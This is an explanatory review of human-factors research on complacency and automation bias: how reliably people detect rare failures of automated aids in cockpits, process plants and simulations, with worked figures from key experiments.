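# Automation reliability, complacency and the detection of rare automation failures

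## What does supervising an automated system involve?

Automation means having a machine do work that a person would otherwise do. Someone usually stays to watch the machine, and to correct it or take over when it goes wrong. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined that job for more than four decades, at first mostly in cockpits and process plants and more recently with AI systems. They have repeatedly worried that people may get worse at noticing a machine's failures as the machine improves. Much of this literature calls the person watching the "operator", but "overseer" is more exact because the person often operates nothing until something breaks.

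Suppose a pilot is flying by hand while an automated routine monitors the engine gauges and corrects any fault it finds. Holding the aircraft on course takes most of the pilot's attention, and the pilot also has to manage the fuel tanks. The routine occasionally misses a fault. No light or sound marks the miss, so the pilot has to notice that a needle has drifted out of its normal range and stayed there, and then step in. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied this arrangement with a flight simulation on a desktop computer, and later experimenters used similar set-ups.

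### Counting what gets through

An automated system's reliability is the share of cases it handles correctly, and its failure rate is the share it does not. In the pilot's aircraft, the cases are engine faults, so a routine that correctly handles 90 of every 100 faults has a reliability of 90% and a failure rate of 10%. Neither figure includes false alarms.

The detection rate describes the overseer. It is the share of the routine's failures that the pilot notices in time, and a pilot who spots the overheating after the engine has seized does not count as having noticed. What neither the routine nor the pilot catches is an undetected failure:

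undetected failures = failure rate × (1 − detection rate)

The two measures need separate names, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an airline replaces a routine with a better one, and the pilot, seeing fewer misses, looks at the gauges less.

| | Old routine | New routine |
|---|---|---|
| Engine faults | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reliability | 90% | 99% |
| Faults the routine misses | 100 | 10 |
| Pilot's detection rate | 80% | 40% |
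| Faults the pilot catches | 80 | 4 |
| Undetected failures | 20 | 6 |

Although the pilot's detection rate has halved, the aircraft is safer by this count. Even a pilot who stopped looking would let only 10 faults through, half as many as before. Undetected failures rise only if the share the pilot misses grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. That can happen when the pilot was very good at detecting faults before the change. If the pilot had caught 95 of the old routine's 100 misses, only 5 would have got through, compared with 6 under the new routine.

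People can catch a smaller share of a reliable machine's failures without letting more failures through. Even if fewer failures go undetected, the change may not have been worth making, because the count doesn't reflect how serious each fault is. If the new routine eliminates trivial faults but leaves the ones that destroy engines, 6 undetected failures may be worse than 20.

### How much of the work the machine does

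An overseer's role also depends on which part of the work is automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. In medicine, a bedside monitor alerts staff to an abnormal symptom, a program combines the symptoms into a diagnosis, the same program or another one recommends a treatment, and an infusion pump delivers the drug. A hospital can automate some of these stages without the others. A doctor may choose the treatment for a diagnosis that software made, or make the diagnosis and let software choose the treatment.

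The level of automation is how much the machine does within each stage. In a talk at NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) described an aid that helps pilots avoid collisions. When the aid assesses the situation, a low level of automation displays all the nearby aircraft and a high level displays only the most likely threat. When it helps with the decision, a low level offers options, such as climbing or turning left, while a high level tells the pilot to climb and sometimes flies the climb itself. In both cases the higher level is quicker to use but harder to check. For example, a pilot who can see only one aircraft cannot tell whether the aid picked the right one.

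Levels of automation can also be defined by who has the authority to decide and act. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris distinguished five such levels, which MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, summarises as follows. With no automation, the person decides and acts. With decision support, the person still does both, but the system makes suggestions. At the third level the system decides and acts if the person agrees, and at the fourth it does so unless the person vetoes it. Under full automation the person does nothing. If the overseer has stopped paying attention altogether, a third-level system waits for agreement, but a fourth-level system goes ahead.

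Stage and level together make up the degree of automation. A system has a higher degree than another if it works at a later stage, at a higher level within the same stage, or both. This lets researchers rank some systems, but not say that one is twice as automated as another. Other systems can't be ranked. For example, one program might announce a single diagnosis and leave the treatment to the doctor, while another leaves the diagnosis to the doctor and then lists some possible treatments. The first works at a higher level and the second at a later stage, and the scheme has no way to weigh level against stage. Where researchers can rank systems, they use the ranking to test what Wickens calls the lumberjack analogy, the claim that more automation helps more while it works and hurts more when it fails.

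Some researchers doubt that the scheme predicts much outside the laboratory. Responding to a critique by Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) argued that simplifying the model in some places and elaborating it in others could address some of Kaber's concerns. The scheme is a useful vocabulary for describing what a given machine does, whether or not it predicts how operators behave.

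### Ways to fail

The most obvious failure is a shutdown. An alarm sounds or a screen goes blank, and the pilot knows that the gauges now need watching. In a silent failure, the routine keeps running but fails to detect a fault, so the pilot can learn of it only from the gauge needle. The routine can also act or advise wrongly. For example, it may report that the left engine is losing oil when the right one is, and a pilot who believes the report shuts down the good engine.

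The boundaries between types of failure are not always sharp. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared "automation gone", in which expected advice was missing, with "automation wrong", in which the advice was incorrect. Missing advice works like a stop for someone who knows that advice was due, but it is a silent failure for someone who takes its absence to mean that all is well.

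A silent failure contributed to the crash of a Northwest Airlines DC-9-82 at Detroit in August 1987, which killed 154 of the 155 people aboard. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) recounts the official finding that the crew had not used the taxi checklist to make sure that the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed, were extended for take-off. The warning system meant to catch this mistake was not working, but its silence did not reveal the failure, because a working system is also silent when it detects no problem.

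Automation can also hide a fault while doing its own job properly. In *Ironies of Automation*, which drew mainly on the process industries, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that an automatic controller counteracts any drift in the quantity it controls. If a valve is slowly failing, the controller compensates, and the readings stay normal until it can compensate no further. By then the process may be beyond anyone's control. People tend to get worse gradually under strain, and engineers had counted this "graceful degradation" as a human strength. Bainbridge wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously" and thought graceful degradation was a bad thing to copy in a machine that somebody has to watch.

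### Noticing and taking over

A pilot who sees the needle out of range must then find out whether the engine or the gauge is at fault, choose a response, and carry it out with manual skills that may be out of practice. Wickens treats these as separate points of breakdown. People may fail to notice that something is wrong, as in his example of a China Airlines crew who did not monitor their engine thrust before the aircraft rolled. They may notice a problem but not understand it, or understand it but no longer have the manual skill that the automation replaced.

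The first two of these are losses of situation awareness, which means knowing the current state of the system and its surroundings and what will happen next. A person can have one part of this knowledge without another. For example, a pilot may know that the oil pressure is low but not how long the engine will last.

Experiments differ in which part of the job they measure. Some measure return-to-manual performance, which is how well people do the task by hand after the experimenter switches the automation off and tells them so. This doesn't show whether they would have noticed an unannounced failure. Others measure detection rate, for example by counting how many of the engine faults missed by the automation people report, but this doesn't show whether they could have handled the fault afterwards. A third measure, routine performance, is how well person and machine do together while the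 automation works. A design can improve routine performance and detection and still leave people unable to do the task when they have to take over.

### Complacency and automation bias

The term "complacency" first referred to a state of mind. Prinzel quotes a 1976 coding manual for aviation incident reports, which defined it as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance", and Wiener's 1981 definition, "a low index of suspicion". He also notes that researchers agreed little on what complacency was or how to measure it. A missed gauge reading is poor evidence of self-satisfaction, since the pilot may have been suspicious of the routine but busy with a crosswind.

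Complacency is better defined by behaviour, as monitoring an automated system less than some standard requires, so that the overseer misses failures or notices them late. The difficulty is then in setting the standard. A pilot who looks at the engine gauges once a minute may miss a fault that appears and does its damage within forty seconds. Missing the fault does not by itself show that the pilot was complacent, because that depends on how often a sensible pilot would have looked, given how rarely the routine fails and what else needed attention.

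Automation bias is relying on an automated aid's output instead of looking for information oneself. It can lead to omission errors, in which a person fails to act on a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when a pilot ignores an abnormal gauge reading because no warning has come. It can also lead to commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice from the aid, as when a pilot shuts down a working engine. Omission errors closely resemble complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, in which attention plays the central part.

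### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge explained why the overseer's job might be hard even for a capable and willing person. She observed that designers often regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that designers could not think how to automate, which are mainly monitoring the automation and taking over from it. Nobody chose those tasks because people are good at them, and designers may have given little thought to supporting them.

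Taking over requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. An experienced process operator brings the plant smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. This skill fades with disuse, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a novice again. Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people retrieve quickly only what they use often. They develop this knowledge by applying it and seeing the results, which classroom teaching does not replace. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, whose successors would never have the chance to acquire them.

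An operator who takes over from automation also needs to know what the plant is doing at the moment. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would sometimes arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which is when they should have more skill and a lighter workload than average.

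Bainbridge argued that monitoring is harder than it looks. She cited studies of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Plants therefore need alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Requiring the operator to write readings in a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. She also acknowledged that people controlling a plant by hand notice odd behaviour in the variables they are using, but may be as poor as monitors at noticing changes in the rest.

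Even an overseer who never tired would face a further difficulty. Designers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. But if designers installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why human judgement should have the last word on what is acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an "impossible task". The argument is strongest where the overseer has only the computer's decision to judge by. It is weaker for the pilot with the engine gauges, who can check the routine by looking at the same gauges it reads.

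Bainbridge's remedies included regular hands-on control and simulator practice. They led her to a last irony, that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

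Most of the paper is argument, supported by other people's studies. It includes no experimental evidence for one of its plainest claims, that operators will not monitor automation effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Ten years later, Parasuraman and colleagues reported what they called the first empirical evidence that such complacency affects performance.

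## Do people miss more failures when automation is more reliable?

In most experiments that compare levels of reliability, people catch a smaller share of the failures when the automation is more reliable, though the difference is sometimes small enough to be due to chance. In the experiment that researchers cite most often for this finding, Parasuraman and colleagues (1993) found no significant difference between high and low reliability. They did find a large difference between automation whose reliability stayed the same and automation whose reliability kept changing.

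### Constant and changing reliability

The team had already described the main experiment in a short report for the US Navy, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992). Twenty-four adults did the same three jobs as the pilot in the earlier example, all on one screen. They kept a drifting target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and watched four gauges that an automated routine was also monitoring. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge's pointer shifted off centre. If the routine caught the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. If the routine missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to press that gauge's key before the fault cleared itself.

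For some participants, the routine consistently caught 14 of every 16 faults (87.5%), and for others it consistently caught 9 of every 16 (56.25%). For the rest, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review gives the levels as 88% and 52%, but the lower figure must be a mistake, since no whole number of faults out of 16 matches it. Everyone completed four 30-minute sessions. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the joystick and fuel tasks because the gauges were automated, but also warned them that the routine was imperfect and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

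People working with constant reliability caught 33% of the routine's failures, and people working with alternating reliability caught 82%. In both conditions, the routine missed an average of about 4.5 faults every ten minutes. At those detection rates, roughly 3 of every 16 faults got past both the routine and the person under constant reliability, compared with fewer than 1 under alternating reliability.

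The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In the Navy report they differed in every ten-minute block after that, but according to the journal article, they diverged after about 20 minutes. The people who caught more failures were no slower to respond and no worse at the joystick and fuel tasks, so they had not done better by neglecting their other work. For the last 20 minutes the experimenters switched the routine off, and participants had to find all 16 faults in each block themselves. The constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up with the other group, although both had detected faults equally well by hand before the experiment began.

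The researchers had predicted this result, reasoning that people form a view of a machine when they first use it and that this view becomes fixed if the machine keeps behaving the same way. It seems unlikely that the alternating group did better simply because regular spells of frequent failures kept them alert. The people whose routine was always 56.25% reliable had seven failures to catch in every block, and they did poorly too.

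In a second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly all the failures however reliable the routine was. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed many of them only when other tasks competed for their attention.

Parasuraman and colleagues reported no significant difference between the constant high-reliability and constant low-reliability subgroups, which they found somewhat surprising. Reliability may make no difference between 56% and 88%, or the experiment may have been too small to show one. If the 24 participants were evenly divided, only six people worked with each constant level. Those with the more reliable automation encountered just 20 failures each before the switch-off, compared with 70 for those with the less reliable automation.

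Later accounts often describe this result inaccurately. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, say the experiment showed that complacency was greatest when reliability was high and constant. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, list it among studies suggesting that people adjust their monitoring to reliability very well. Neither summary fits the data in the Navy report, where people did badly when reliability was constant, whether it was high or low.

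### Experiments that varied reliability

Other researchers have tested the level of reliability more directly. In a 1993 study by May and colleagues, as summarised by Merritt and colleagues, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even with the least reliable automation they did worse than people who had no automation and found every fault themselves. Merritt and colleagues also count a 2004 experiment by Bagheri and Jamieson among those linking complacency to high reliability. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 people with no pilot training a similar flight simulation at low, moderate or high reliability, after either 30 or 60 minutes of training with the automation. They too concluded that high, unchanging reliability increased complacency, which they defined as failing to detect automation malfunctions.

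The most detailed figures come from an experiment on 65 engineering students, which Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey first reported in a 2012 conference paper, *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*. The students did the same three tasks for half an hour, but the automation was only a warning light. The light signalled that a gauge was out of range, and the students had to find which one and press the key. Four groups of 13 had lights of different reliability, and a fifth group had no light.

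The students with the least reliable light caught 74.87% of the faults it missed. That figure fell to 70.51%, 57.69% and 51.28% in the groups with increasingly reliable lights. With 13 people in each group and 48 faults per person, these percentages correspond to the counts below.

| Reliability of the light | 68.75% | 75% | 87.5% | 93.75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 624 | 624 | 624 | 624 |
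| Faults the light missed | 195 | 156 | 78 | 39 |
| Of these, faults the students caught | 146 | 110 | 45 | 20 |
| Faults missed by both | 49 | 46 | 33 | 19 |

The detection rate fell at every step, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. This is partly because a student with the best light had only three failures to catch in half an hour, so one lapse changed that student's score by 33 percentage points. Any experiment on rare failures has this problem, because the rarer the failures are, the less data each participant provides on how often people miss them.

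The share of failures that the students caught fell, but so did the number they missed, from 49 to 19. The journal article reports the combined performance of student and light, which also takes into account the times when the light came on and the student still did not correct the fault. On that measure, the four groups corrected 90.7%, 92.5%, 93.3% and 95.8% of all faults, compared with 73.2% for the students who had no light. The differences among the four groups with a light were again not significant, but each did significantly better than the group without one.

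The least reliable light also had a drawback that these totals don't include. Over the half hour, the students who used it spent more and more time looking at the gauges, and their joystick control got worse while everyone else's improved. Onnasch and colleagues relate this to Wickens and Dixon's meta-analysis of 22 studies, in which combined performance rose with reliability, but automation less than about 70% reliable was worse than none.

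The students with the better lights underestimated how reliable the lights were. When asked after 20 of the 30 minutes, they gave average estimates of 80% for the 87.5% light and 87% for the 93.75% light. So they missed more failures even though they overestimated how often the lights failed.

One larger experiment found almost no effect of reliability. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored three automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. They detected failures at about the same rate on all three. Eye tracking showed that they divided their attention about equally among the displays, and the researchers inferred that they had judged the system as a whole rather than each part separately. This is good evidence that people do not always scrutinize a reliable component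 less when it sits beside unreliable ones. It is weaker evidence about people whose automation is all reliable, because every participant also monitored a display that failed 30% of the time. Participants failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they caught fewer failures when the workload was high.

### When the automation fails only once

In most of these experiments, the automation fails every few minutes. *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) came closer to normal working life by having it fail only once. When people had several tasks to do, only about half caught the failure, and fewer caught it when it came late in the session than when it came early.

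De Waard and colleagues (1999) found something similar in a driving simulator, where an automated highway system controlled the cars. When the system failed to respond to an emergency, only about half of the 20 drivers took over. With so few drivers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 30% to 70%. Some of those who didn't take over may also have noticed the danger but expected the car to brake.

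Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, used more realistic conditions. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while an automated system watched several displays and corrected the faults it found. Onnasch and colleagues report that the system's reliability was 87%, 98% or 99.7%, and that participants worked for three sessions of about 100 minutes each. People with the more reliable system caught fewer of its failures and responded to them more slowly. In another study, Bailey and Scerbo tested whether people could detect a single failure over three sessions. They concluded from both studies that realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring.

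In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, the dissertation on which the article builds, Bailey (2004) called the complexity of the monitoring task one of the most important influences on performance. People did worst on the displays that demanded the most thought, and they got worse at those as they gained experience. A gauge needle out of range is easy to recognise. High reliability may do more harm than the gauge experiments suggest when people must compare several readings to detect a failure.

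### An experiment that found no loss

Thackray and Touchstone (1989) found no complacency in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, though they had expected to. Forty students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to spot any two at the same altitude on the same path by constantly comparing the numbers beside the aircraft. Half the students had a computer aid that alerted them to such pairs. The aid missed two of the 24 pairs, one in the first half hour and one near the end.

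The aided students caught 35 of the 40 failures (87.5%). The unaided students, who had to find every pair themselves, caught 36 of the same 40 (90%). Thackray and Touchstone suggested that their instructions and the students' motivation might explain the similar results. They had told the aided group that backing up the computer was an important part of the job, and in their experience college students took such simulations seriously and often seemed to see themselves as real controllers. The two groups rated their own effort and attentiveness similarly at the end, which fits that explanation.

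Another possible explanation is that Thackray and Touchstone's students had only the radar screen to watch. In the work of Parasuraman and colleagues, people who had only the gauges to watch also caught nearly everything. The students also had 90 seconds to find each pair, compared with ten seconds for each gauge fault, so someone who looked at the screen only occasionally could still find the pair. With five misses in one group and four in the other, the experiment could not have revealed a moderate difference between the groups.

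### Are people worse at catching the first failure?

Someone who has never seen a machine fail has little reason to watch it closely, but may start to after it fails once. If so, people should respond worse to the first failure they encounter than to later ones, which researchers call the first-failure effect. This matters for very reliable automation because the first failure an overseer encounters may be the only one.

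Thackray and Touchstone's results support it less than they first seem to. The aided students took an average of 28.2 seconds to find the first pair that the aid missed, twice the 14.1 seconds that unaided students needed for the same pairs. By the second failure the difference was no longer significant, at 26.0 seconds against 23.9. The aided students had hardly become any faster, and the gap closed because the unaided students slowed down, as people in earlier experiments on this task had done over two hours.

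The number of failures caught supports the opposite conclusion. All the missed pairs came in the last half hour, so all 20 aided students caught the first failure but only 15 caught the second. A few students also took very long to respond to the first failure, which raised the average delay and made it a poor guide to what a typical student did.

Other experiments cast doubt on the idea that one failure makes people vigilant for long. The constant-reliability group in the gauge experiment experienced failures in every ten-minute block and kept missing most of them. Bailey found that people monitoring highly reliable systems continued to get worse with experience. But the students with the least reliable warning light watched the gauges more as the session went on. Onnasch and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a single failure changed people's trust and behaviour.

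These results may be easier to reconcile if the failure that matters is the first one a person notices. A participant who overlooks a drifting needle, and sees it back in its normal place ten seconds later, has probably learned nothing about the routine. People who catch failures early would then become more watchful, while those who miss them would go on believing that all was well. Experiments with a single failure cannot test this, because they have no later failure to compare it with and so cannot separate the effect of being first from the effect of being rare.

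### From the laboratory to systems in use

The automation in these experiments failed far more often than people would accept in service. The "high-reliability" routine of 1993 missed two faults every ten minutes, or 12 an hour. The best warning light in the Berlin experiment missed six an hour, and the radar aid missed one. A routine that failed once in a year of continuous running would fail about 100,000 times less often than the 1993 routine. Even Bailey and Scerbo's automation, at 99.7% reliability, failed once in every 333 cases.

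The faults are also unrealistically common. A participant in the gauge experiments dealt with a malfunction about every 40 seconds, while a working pilot may go for months without one. Two systems with the same reliability can therefore differ greatly in how often their operators see them fail. A routine that handles 99% of faults fails about once an hour if there are 100 faults an hour, and about once a century if there is one fault a year. The experiments do not establish whether people respond to the share of cases the automation gets wrong or to the time since they last saw it fail.

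Parasuraman and colleagues suggested in their 1992 report that complacency could limit performance after a total breakdown even if a system had been between 99% and 100% reliable. This was conjecture, because the automated routine they tested was never more than 87.5% reliable. Thackray and Touchstone were more cautious, and thought a definite answer might require long field studies in which researchers introduced rare failures into real or highly realistic work.

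Any prediction for such systems depends heavily on how one extrapolates from the laboratory results. In the Berlin experiment, detection fell by about 24 percentage points as reliability rose from 68.75% to 93.75%. If detection kept falling at the same rate per point of reliability, people would still catch about 45% of the failures of an almost perfect system. But the failure rate also fell by a factor of five over that range. If detection dropped by another 24 points with each further fivefold fall in the failure rate, people would catch almost nothing by the time reliability reached 99.75%. The differences in detection were not significant, so the data are too weak to show which extrapolation is right. The single-failure experiments, in which about half the participants caught the failure, fit the first better, but those participants had come to a laboratory for an hour or two and could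 guess that something was going to happen.

Even if the worse of the two curves were right, it would not mean that more faults went undetected. With the best light in the Berlin experiment, about 3% of all faults escaped both the light and the student. A light that was more than 97% reliable would let fewer through even if nobody looked at the gauges. But the overseer would lose most of the ability to catch the light's remaining failures.

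## What happens when a decision aid stays silent or gives wrong advice?

If an aid flags most problems, its silence is evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose the engine gauges show a fault on one check in ten, and an aid flags 94% of faults and never gives a false alert. When the aid is silent, the chance of a fault is only about 0.7%. A pilot who takes silence to mean "no problem" is therefore nearly always right, but can't tell from the silence when the aid has missed a fault.

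### Both errors in one task

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured omission and commission errors in the same simulated flight. Skitka's final report to NASA on the project, *Automation*, describes the set-up. Eighty students each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes. They kept a moving circle centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft reached a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges. If one gauge went into its red zone, they had to press that gauge's button, but if three did so together, they had to press a reset button instead. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if the student didn't respond. For half the students, a computer aid in one corner of the screen announced these events and which button to press.

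In this task, students can make omission and commission errors even though the gauges are accurate and in plain view. In an omission error, a gauge might move into the red while a student is chasing the circle with the joystick. The aid displays nothing, and the student, who is used to seeing a message whenever a gauge needs attention, keeps watching the circle. Ten seconds later the gauge is back to normal. In a commission error, three gauges might go red together while the aid displays a message to press the button for just one of them. The student follows the message, despite having learned to press the reset button in this situation and having done so many times.

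The experimenters had told the aided students that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid was not. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six. The aided students missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong directives. Nine of the 39 students in this analysis followed all six, and one followed none.

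The gap between 41% and 3% slightly overstates how well the unaided students did, because the experimenters counted an unannounced event as missed only if the student pressed nothing. The unaided students failed about 18% of the time on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, where only a correct response counted.

When those 88 events are included, the aided students made fewer errors in total than the unaided students, according to the averages in the NASA report. Skitka and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the unaided students outperformed the aided ones, which is true for the events where the aid failed.

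| Average errors per student | With aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 4.97 | 16.15 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| 6 events with a wrong directive | 3.92 | 0 |
| All 100 events | 11.33 | 16.33 |

The figure is zero because a student who receives no directives cannot follow a wrong one. The totals add up only if the unaided students are credited with full marks on those six events, which they probably would not have earned. So the aid prevented about eleven ordinary mistakes per student and added about six new ones. That is a net benefit if all mistakes are equally serious, but it may be a net harm if the new ones include shutting down a working engine.

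The aided students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. They made little use of the attention they saved, since they were not significantly better with the joystick and found the work just as difficult. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. But they answered that question afterwards, and people who had relied on the aid might well describe it that way.

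### Pilots and two-person crews

Students flying a simulation for course credit may not care much about a missed gauge, but pilots, who have more reason to care about an engine fire, also followed false messages. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) described trials from the same research programme in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Beforehand, the experimenters reminded them that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the cockpit's alerting display falsely announced a fire, nearly all of them shut down an engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

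Aviation Today also mentioned a study by other researchers in which 75% of crews shut down an engine if they had a checklist that automatically sensed the aircraft's state, compared with 25% if they had a paper checklist.

Skitka's team tested whether a second person helps, using 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and the rest in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped to monitor and did two-digit multiplications. On average, the crews missed 31% of the unannounced events and followed 54% of the wrong directives, and the pairs did no better than the students who worked alone. If each member of a pair had independently missed 31% of the unannounced events, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time. Perhaps both were waiting for the aid to alert them, or each left the monitoring to the other. The multiplications may also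 have kept the second student too busy to help much. In a parallel simulation, two-pilot crews also made these errors, but there were no lone pilots for comparison.

The same experiment tested three ways of getting people to check. Telling students that they must verify every directive made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each directive on the screen. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance, and how to avoid them, reduced the average number of wrong directives that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not reduce omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in their journal article on the crews. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is fair if "prevent" means "eliminate", but it understates the effect of the explanation,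 which cut commission errors by about a third.

### Advice that disappears and advice that is wrong

Skitka's students followed wrong directives more often than they missed unannounced events, but the two kinds of event also differed in other ways. In a cleaner comparison by Wickens and colleagues, participants diagnosed problems in a simulated process with an aid that gave perfect advice for several trials. Then, without warning, the aid gave one group no advice and the other group wrong advice. This was the first failure either group had seen, so neither had learned to expect its kind of error. Differences in such expectations had confounded earlier comparisons.

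While the advice was correct, people were faster and more accurate than a control group with no aid, and their workload was lower. Both kinds of failure undid some of these benefits. When the advice disappeared, people took longer and were somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

The likely reason is that people without advice have to solve the problem by hand, which takes time, while people with wrong advice already have an answer and can stop looking. Silent failures may still be serious, because these participants could probably tell that their advice was missing, and Skitka's students could not.

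Wickens and colleagues recommended that an aid indicate when it is less confident, so that people know when to check its advice. This would help only with errors that the aid makes when its confidence is low.

### Did people look before following wrong advice?

A person who follows wrong advice may never have looked at the evidence against it, may have looked but decided to believe the aid, or may have looked without taking the evidence in. These problems need different remedies, since urging people to check is little use if they have already checked and noticed nothing wrong.

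Skitka used written scenarios to test whether people favor a computer over other sources of information. In one, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. The scenario stated how reliable each source was. Students mostly sided with the more reliable source, and had no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. Scenarios about a car and a nuclear plant also showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulation had failed to check the gauges rather than discounted them.

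This is good evidence against a general belief that computers are more reliable than gauges. It is weaker evidence about what people do while flying, because the experimenters showed the students both readings and made sure they understood them, which left no chance to overlook anything.

Another possible cause is a readiness to act that has little to do with computers. In the nuclear plant scenario, students sided in about two-thirds of their choices with the source that recommended a shutdown, whether it was the computer or the gauges. The wrong directives in the flight simulation always told people to do something, so this readiness may account for some of the 65%.

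Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded which readings 56 engineering students checked as they supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule and diagnosed its faults. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so the computer could log every check. An alarm announced each fault, and for 42 of the students an aid also diagnosed it. The experimenters had warned the students to check every diagnosis. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students accepted it. Of the 14 students who had no aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

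Only seven of those 18 had skipped a reading they needed. The other 11 had opened every reading necessary to see that the diagnosis was wrong. The students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, while those who accepted it spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right.

In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Eleven of 88 students accepted it, nine of whom had never seen the aid fail before. Accepting it was no more common after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. The 11 students divided as follows:

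| What the student had done | Students |
|---|---|
| Had not opened all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Had opened them all but could not report them correctly | 4 |
| Had opened them all, reported them correctly and accepted the diagnosis anyway | 1 |

Poor memory alone does not explain the middle row, because only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had similar gaps in what they could report.

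Manzey and colleagues described the four students as looking but not seeing. Three of them reported that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the diagnosis were correct, when it was much lower. They may have glanced at the reading without registering it, but they may also have interpreted it in the light of the diagnosis, or filled in the expected value afterwards. Manzey and colleagues thought it unlikely that the diagnosis had biased the students' interpretation, because they were well trained and the readings were unambiguous. But such a bias would produce errors in this direction.

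Pilots have made a similar mistake. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios that allowed both kinds of error. When the pilots later described their decisions, they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. An overseer who misremembers in this way will sincerely claim to have checked the advice, so asking people whether they checked is a poor way to find out.

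Across the two life-support experiments, 29 students accepted a wrong diagnosis, and 16 of them had opened everything they needed to check it. Skitka's explanation, that people fail to check, therefore accounts for fewer than half of these cases. It may account for a larger share in other studies. In earlier studies with a similar simulation, Bahner and colleagues found that between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, and most of those who did had not checked it fully. The explanation may also fit Skitka's own students better, because they had to hold a joystick steady while the gauges moved. People seem to knowingly overrule the evidence only rarely. There was one case in the second life-support experiment, the only one of the two that could identify this behavior.

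### Why silence is harder to guard against

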